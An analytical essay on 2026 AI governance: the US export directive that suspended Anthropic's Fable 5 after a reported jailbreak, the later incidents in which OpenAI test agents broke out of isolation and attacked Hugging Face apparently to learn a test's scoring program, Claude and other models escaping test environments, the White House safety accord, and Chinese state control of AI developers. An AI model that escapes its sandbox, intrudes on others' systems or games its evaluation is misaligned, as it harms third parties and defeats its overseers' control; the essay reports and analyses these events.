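The directive was a letter to Amodei from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover exports of advanced chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

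Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not give access to the model to a French engineer in Chicago or to its own foreign employees, any more than to a customer in Paris.

Companies can block users by location far more easily than by citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' citizenship in real time, and many requests came from people it did not deal with directly. Suppose an American retailer had built Fable 5 into its sales software. Anthropic would know which retailer was sending the requests, but not that a Canadian employee had typed one of them. Even a check that caught 99 of every 100 foreign users would have left Anthropic in violation of the order, which took effect immediately. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching both models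 off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The worldwide shutdown was not simply an accident of drafting, since officials had told Anthropic that afternoon to take the models down. But the government later showed that a narrower measure was possible when, on 26 June, it allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A similar list might have kept essential American users connected from the start, though it would not have helped the general public or foreign customers.

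### How serious the flaw was

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, although he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology useful to an adversary's military intelligence. Sacks, still an adviser to the administration, gave the public explanation. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reports, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

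Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every known safeguard has gaps.

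By 30 June, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But the company said that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people who defend computer systems ask every day.

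Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose, but no official has publicly contradicted the tests. Taken alone, the flaw looks like a weak reason to withdraw a product from customers worldwide.

Officials had a better argument about Mythos, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, so only the safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from its dangerous abilities. After researchers found a small gap within days of the release, it was reasonable to ask whether a larger one existed. Anthropic could answer that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours looking for one. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no known method can provide them.

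### What Anthropic agreed to

Talks in Washington reached an impasse by 16 June, and two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. The technical part of the deal was a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, which users complained about after Fable 5 returned, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

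Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and assign its own staff to help test them.
- It would report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and share its intelligence on threats before publishing it.
- It would set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for its tests.
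- It would work with officials and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Separately, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scoring system for jailbreaks. The draft measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique that led to the order would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. Such a score would give officials a firmer basis for action than a phone call, but companies that sell AI models are writing the scale.

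Anthropic made all four commitments, and nothing in its post stops the Commerce Department from sending another letter, to Anthropic or to anyone else. Anthropic had recently filed to list its shares, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will. That gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle even if it thought the order unjustified.

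Other developers soon came under similar pressure. An administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI, which was preparing GPT-5.6, to limit the model to vetted partners at first. Within a month of signing an order that ruled out licences, the administration was getting something close to prior approval by asking for it. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

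### A fast response that came late

The government stopped a public model about a day after Jassy's call. Roosevelt's government took 37 months to put the atomic project under Groves, and the Pentagon took about seven months to move its classified work off Claude. The Commerce Department was faster because it used an existing law and had to change only who could use the models. It needed no new staff, replacement product or vote in Congress.

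The response came 66 days after the announcement of Mythos. US officials had known since April that such models existed and had discussed them with Anthropic for weeks, but when Fable 5 came out they still had no agreed threshold for danger and no settled procedure for stopping a release. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, anyone could have misused it for three days, and a recall cannot undo an attack or retrieve information that users already have.

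The directive also restricted access to the models rather than their development. Anthropic kept both models and could keep training their successors. Foreign-born staff who needed the models for their work lost access, which might have slowed the company's research had the controls lasted, but its American staff could still use them. A company planning to use a powerful system for a pivotal act would have no reason to sell it first. It would run the system inside its own data centres, where Amazon's researchers could not test it and a ban on foreign customers would have little effect. To stop that, the government would need inspectors or some legal power over training and internal use, and it gained neither in June.

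The Cairo Review questions who had the authority to decide. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House staff improvised the decision, and the Review expects such crises to create new state powers faster than legislation will. It also notes that cloud providers may become unofficial regulators, since Amazon both hosts Anthropic's models and alerted the government. This arrangement can help the government respond faster, but it depends on companies being willing to report their business partners.

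### Critics and defenders

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design export powers for models that people use over the internet without receiving a copy, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the dispute ended without settling these legal questions.

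Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether its purpose was to punish Anthropic. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress feared that AI companies would become less open with the government. Murphy's objection matters more for anyone who relies on early warning. Anthropic had told officials about the release and worked with them on testing, and it still lost the product. A company that expects the same treatment may tell officials as little as the law allows, so officials may learn about dangerous models only from rivals or after an attack.

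The administration's defenders say Anthropic brought the order on itself. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and senior officials told Politico they had used export controls only after asking the company to cooperate for hours. Another source told Axios the episode "would have never happened" had Anthropic fixed the problem or paused access. The defenders' criticism of the company's tone is reasonable, but their argument is weaker on timing, because 90 minutes is very little time to investigate a report and retrain a safeguard.

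Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so. The DeepLearning.AI article is more doubtful about any state role and warns that regulatory capture could leave only a few approved models on the market. It discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

Outside the United States, the argument was mostly about dependence. The MP Al Carns said that British hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The directive had treated allies and rivals alike. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) notes the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let American chips reach China.

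## The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 and the White House accord

Ten days after Fable 5 came back online, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without anyone's permission. Other developers soon reported similar failures in their own models, and some of their leaders asked the government for tighter control. If visible progress leads governments to intervene early, it should have done so in this case.

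### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR also found that about 700 had joined the attack, and thought the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

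By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anadolu Agency reported in July that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed cases in which models got beyond their test environments, and one of OpenAI's involved Australia's Medicare health system.

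Yudkowsky had warned that a capable system would have reason to hide until it could strike decisively. These agents acted early, and people noticed within days. But the agents' actions fell far short of a bid for power. A program that breaks into a website to improve its test score looks more like a dangerous product than a rival to the state, so officials could reasonably see the incidents as faults for the manufacturers to repair.

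The public warning also came later than it could have. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A government with inspectors inside OpenAI might have learned of those warnings months before the hacking began.

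### The accord and the bodies that followed

That same day, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it. The signers began from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promised four layers of checks:

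1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

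If a model gets out of a test environment, the monitoring should catch it, the internal team should make sure engineers close the gap, and the auditor should check the repair and report to the board committee. None of these steps requires the company to tell the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so the company works with its own auditor.

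Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The signers acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the four layers into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

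Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, but his announcement gave it no power over the companies.

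The Justice Department formed its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. The memorandum gives the task force six tasks, mostly coordinating the department's investigations and lawsuits, setting enforcement priorities and advising on legislation. The department says it is concerned about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. A developer whose own model breaks into a stranger's network might fall into that last group, but the memorandum does not address this case directly. Department lawyers may also have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, which the National Law Review expects to slow them down.

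On 3 December, officials met the six companies again, with SpaceX in the place of xAI. The White House then published dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

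These dates turned general promises into ones that outsiders can check, but they are late. The accord came 78 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and the deadline for minimum standards falls 202 days after it. The Commerce Department had stopped Fable 5 in about a day over a much smaller problem. Even if every company meets every date, officials will still have no power to stop a training run.

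### What the companies asked for

Amodei had already asked for more than the accord gave. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in June, argued that transparency rules were no longer enough. He wanted specialist testers, from public or state-approved private bodies, to examine frontier models before release. The government could then block or reverse the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). That article appeared on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department used an export rule to exercise almost exactly this power over Anthropic, without the protections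 he had requested.

In September, after the summer's incidents, Amodei made an unusual request for a chief executive. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators with nearly as much access as employees have, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to allowing such evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same.

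*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a general pacing of the frontier. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

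The waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop that worried Bostrom. Suppose a company finishes a much more capable model on 1 March. Under a 90-day wait, it could not use the model to develop its successor until 30 May, though its staff could keep working with older models. If AI research were running at ten times today's speed, the company could otherwise make 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace in those three months.

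Power over training matters even more for who is in control. It would close the gap that the Fable 5 order left by giving the state a veto at the stage where a company could privately build a decisive lead. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

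The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the principles but doubted they would have much force. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules but reveals little, so someone would have to judge whether it was good enough. He added that companies had not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The same weakness would undermine the accord's auditors, who have no legal backing.

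A few hours after Amodei, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with human values could escape human control if it became far more intelligent than the people overseeing it. They therefore proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold.

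OpenAI proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four words. If it gives both words a probability of 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2, so lower perplexity means a better model.

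Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies. It also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

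Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman assigned no specific role to governments. OpenAI's proposal also left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Baruch and Gromyko had failed to agree on the last two questions, inspection and punishment, in 1946.

A law like Amodei's would be left to the Congress elected in November, which first meets in January 2027. His five principles are only an early outline, so members would have to write most of the bill. He was more specific about China, backing three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as other ways to restrain it while American companies took more care.

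### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, now chair of the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a plan for an industry body that would test and approve models before release. He said both Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the plan. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China pulled ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, collects these remarks.

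Sacks made his fullest argument on 13 September, in a post answering Amodei's first pacing essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes it at length. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like. He said they also have selfish reasons to do so, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and their customers want reliable products. He argued that if they ask for new regulation first, they are using public fear to get the rules they prefer. He added that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be an independent evaluator.

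The post proposes a simple test of the companies' sincerity, and by the end of November both had partly passed it. In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed its next training run. Neither step proves the companies are sincere, because OpenAI stopped after embarrassing failures and Anthropic's six-week delay was short.

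Sacks's advice is harder to follow than he suggests. A company that slows down alone can lose its lead and, as OpenAI points out, cannot tell whether the others are slowing down too. Sacks said the two companies should simply "agree not to build" superintelligence and stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way. But if the two really are a duopoly, competition lawyers would worry about an agreement to hold back their best products.

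Amodei replied in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal rules. These positions count against the charge, because a firm trying to capture its regulator would normally want a single federal law that overrides tougher state laws and protects compliant companies from lawsuits.

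They do not answer every part of the charge. Testing, auditing and embedded evaluators cost roughly as much for a small developer as for a large one, and Anthropic can pay more easily than a small developer can. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) makes this point and adds that large firms have more influence over common standards. Exempting developers below a certain size could reduce the burden on newcomers, although those that kept growing would eventually lose the exemption.

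Suspicion of the companies can also lead to support for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. Karpf doesn't trust Amodei to set the pace, but he also thinks that a race between a few unregulated companies will produce the worst outcomes. He wants legislators to write the rules without letting the companies dictate them. Sacks's evidence about motives is as compatible with this approach as with leaving the companies to police themselves.

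### Why Washington did not take command

**Lack of capacity** explains some of the government's restraint. Amodei wrote that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years Congress can take to act. The executive branch also had few staff for the job, and the named members of the Super Intelligence Force already held other senior posts. OpenAI itself took a week after the attack to trace it to its own agents. If officials had taken command of OpenAI in August, they would have depended on the same staff who had missed the problem.

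But some useful powers need little government capacity. The White House could have asked the signers to send it their auditors' reports, or to report every escape within a day. Amodei's plan would use licensed private testers, who could do much of the work that officials lack the staff for. The government also has some expertise. At the December meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

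**Competition with China** was the reason Trump and his advisers gave most often. When he postponed the executive order in May, he said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also criticized the proposed slowdown, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance.

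This concern is a serious objection to mandatory waiting periods. If the American lead over China were nine months, two 90-day waits in a year could use up to two-thirds of it. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, especially with tighter controls on chips. Competition is a much weaker objection to outside audits, because they need not delay anything. The White House had already accepted audits in principle.

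It also fits awkwardly with Sacks's own position. On 14 September he told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also warned that if American companies paused all development, the Chinese would "race ahead", as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports. Yet a day earlier he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He was speaking only to those two companies, but by his account they are the frontier. A voluntary slowdown would reduce the US lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so his objection to regulation must rest mainly on who makes the decision.

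**Ideology** accounts for that part. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, and that July's AI Action Plan treated a hands-off policy as the best way to win the race, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration had since become less hands-off, arranging voluntary testing in June 2026 and adding outside auditors through the accord. But the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, still stated a policy of working "collaboratively with the private sector". Conservative writers gave reasons to be cautious about government power. Blaze Media recalled that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, had withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated.

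A belief in small government can't be the whole explanation, because the same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor and had taken Fable 5 offline with a letter. It was willing to coerce a single company but refused a permanent rule for all of them. A law with the protections Amodei wanted would bind officials as well as companies, while officials who act by letter and phone call can punish one company and spare another. Keeping that freedom may be part of the reason the administration preferred a voluntary accord, though none of its members has said so.

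Amodei's worry about slow legislation may therefore matter less than it seems. The government had months of public warning and tools it could use within a day. It chose to leave decisions about training with the companies, even though two of their leaders had said the companies could not safely set the pace alone.

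## How the Chinese state controls its AI developers

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, whereas the US government still had no settled way of approving new AI models when Fable 5 appeared. China's leading developers are mostly private firms, like their American rivals, and Beijing has not seized any of them. Officials can control releases at home fairly easily, but they have had more trouble when technology, researchers, data and whole companies move abroad. Most of their new measures in 2025 and 2026 deal with that problem.

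### The halted listing of Ant Group

Chinese officials can block a private company's plans without owning it, as they did with Ant Group in November 2020. Ant, the financial firm that Jack Ma had built out of Alibaba's payments business, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

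Regulators then made Ant reorganise under closer supervision, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of it. The company stayed in private hands. Ma was back in favour by February 2025, when he attended a meeting that President Xi Jinping held with leading entrepreneurs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended and would have known what had happened to Ant.

### The tools officials already had

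If a start-up in Hangzhou trains a language model and wants to sell it, then as the company grows it faces, one after another, the state controls that The Cairo Review lists.

1. Before it opens a chatbot to the public, it carries out a security assessment and registers the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Much of the testing concerns political content.
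2. Its customers' data brings further duties. Chinese law protects "important data" and, more strictly, "core data", because leaks could harm national security. Officials can inspect the company and punish it for a leak.
3. Once three Communist Party members work there, the Party's constitution calls for a branch, and company law obliges the firm to support the branch's activities. The branch does not normally run the business, but it gives the Party a regular channel to managers and staff.
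4. A larger model needs more chips than the company can buy. The commission that supervises the central state-owned enterprises has been pressing them to invest in computing capacity, so the start-up may end up renting from the state.
5. Government agencies and state-owned firms are also large customers, and they can favour developers that follow official standards.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) combines several of these tools. It provides for government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing capacity, official evaluation of models, and a national system for monitoring data centres and directing work between them. It also calls for officials to manage AI risks throughout a system's life.

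Registration lets the state block public releases. Rented computing and state customers give it more control over what developers build, because a developer that depends on them has good reason to build what officials want. It is unclear how much the strongest developers depend on them, and DeepSeek, at least, has raised billions of dollars from private investors.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at a much lower cost. On the day of R1's release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. The government soon began to treat the company's staff as a national asset. By March, officials had advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because they feared leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission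 before leaving*.

A year later the advice had become a rule for some founders, researchers and executives at firms including DeepSeek and Alibaba, who needed official approval before any trip abroad, according to the Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026. State enterprises have long held the passports of senior managers, but extending such limits to private firms was unusual. Officials also chose people by how important their work was to the country, not by rank. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in September officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many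 people the limits cover.

The state holds only a small stake in DeepSeek, despite its interest in the staff. When DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026, it raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. The government's AI investment fund had at one point planned to lead the round but put in only around $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. That is about 2% of the money raised and at most 0.3% of the company. Liang, who had owned nearly 90% before the round, added about $3 billion himself and kept control.

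The fund got better terms than the other investors, who had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the ban, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which cites Reuters. With 0.3% of the votes, the fund can't outvote Liang, so its stake is probably more useful as a source of information and a sign of official interest. Beijing had used small stakes this way before. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. DeepSeek's later round of nearly $16 billion included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, so the state's share may have grown since.

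Officials have also pushed AI companies towards Chinese chips. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports President Trump's claim that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chip makers improve how well their chips run powerful models. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), though it may have been trained on other chips. Chinese manufacturers now hold 41% of the domestic market for AI processors. Beijing's pressure isn't the only cause, because American export limits would also have pushed DeepSeek towards Chinese chips.

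### Manus, the company that tried to leave

Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. After a funding round led by the American investor Benchmark, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion.

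| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus |
| January 2026 | Several Chinese regulators begin reviewing the deal |
| March 2026 | Officials stop two co-founders from leaving China |
| April 2026 | The state planning agency orders the parties to cancel the deal |
| By 12 June 2026 | Meta has cut its operating and data ties with Manus |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users it is returning to independence |

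The planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its acquisition of Manus after the deal had closed and Meta had begun building Manus's technology into its own products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that such a deal was hard to unwind, so the order was mostly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit with Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But the order had more effect than this person suggested, as the companies had separated by June, according to Lee (2026) in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus was also deleting some users' data from the months under Meta.

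Herd argued that a company that moves abroad only changes which state can control it. Manus moved abroad, but China still had enough control to cancel its sale to Meta. The founders were in China when officials stopped them from leaving, and Meta had its own reasons to avoid a long fight with Beijing. A founder who moved everyone out of China and never went back would be harder to pressure, which may be one reason officials now want to approve relatives' trips as well.

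Cancelling the sale still took 225 days from the purchase to Manus's announcement, about as long as the Pentagon needed to move its classified work off Claude. By then Meta's engineers had worked with the technology for months, and cancelling the sale could not remove the knowledge they had gained.

### Rules for models that go abroad

After Manus, officials considered limiting access to the models themselves. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. They also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could invest in start-ups. Two sources said officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software.

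On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list that China bans or restricts for export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft as requiring an export licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
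- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

No model currently meets the first test, because the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that amount. Four models meet the second, including Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, but none from DeepSeek do. The third could cover almost any prominent model, since rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify whose to use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls concern models trained on "important data". If officials read that term strictly, the controls would cover considerably fewer models.

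The draft is much less strict about some ways of going abroad than others. Suppose Moonshot builds a successor to Kimi K3 that meets one of the tests.

| What Moonshot does | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model over the internet | Nothing |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | An automatic licence |
| Installs the model in its own data centre abroad | An automatic licence may be available |
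| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | A full export licence |
| Sells itself to a foreign company | A full export licence, on ChinaTalk's reading |

China's draft regulates the transfer of the technology itself, whereas the American order against Fable 5 restricted online use. Regulating transfers fits the legal idea of an export better and is much easier to obey, because a company knows when it hands over its weights. But it offers little protection against foreigners who misuse a Chinese model online.

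One part of the controls took effect at once, requiring companies to register covered exports with the Commerce Ministry in advance and to judge for themselves which exports are covered. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a claim from a social media account of the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing within six days of the announcement. The account had an interest in calming foreign users, but if the claim is right, officials now learn of some releases in advance and have not held them up. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, still described the scope of the controls as unsettled.

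Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out in July that Beijing could already limit open releases and had chosen not to, presumably because the risks did not worry it enough. The October draft mostly confirms that choice but makes it easier to reverse. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, but is not stopping it now.

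### Requests that went to Claude

Chinese officials know less about their developers than this list of powers suggests. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude. It alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, letting them think a Chinese model was answering, and had used Claude's answers as training data. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* gives Anthropic's figures of 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

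Some requests were sensitive. Anthropic said DeepSeek had passed on the work of engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, including data for checking a person's movements against police records. Moonshot's traffic included footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some near army facilities.

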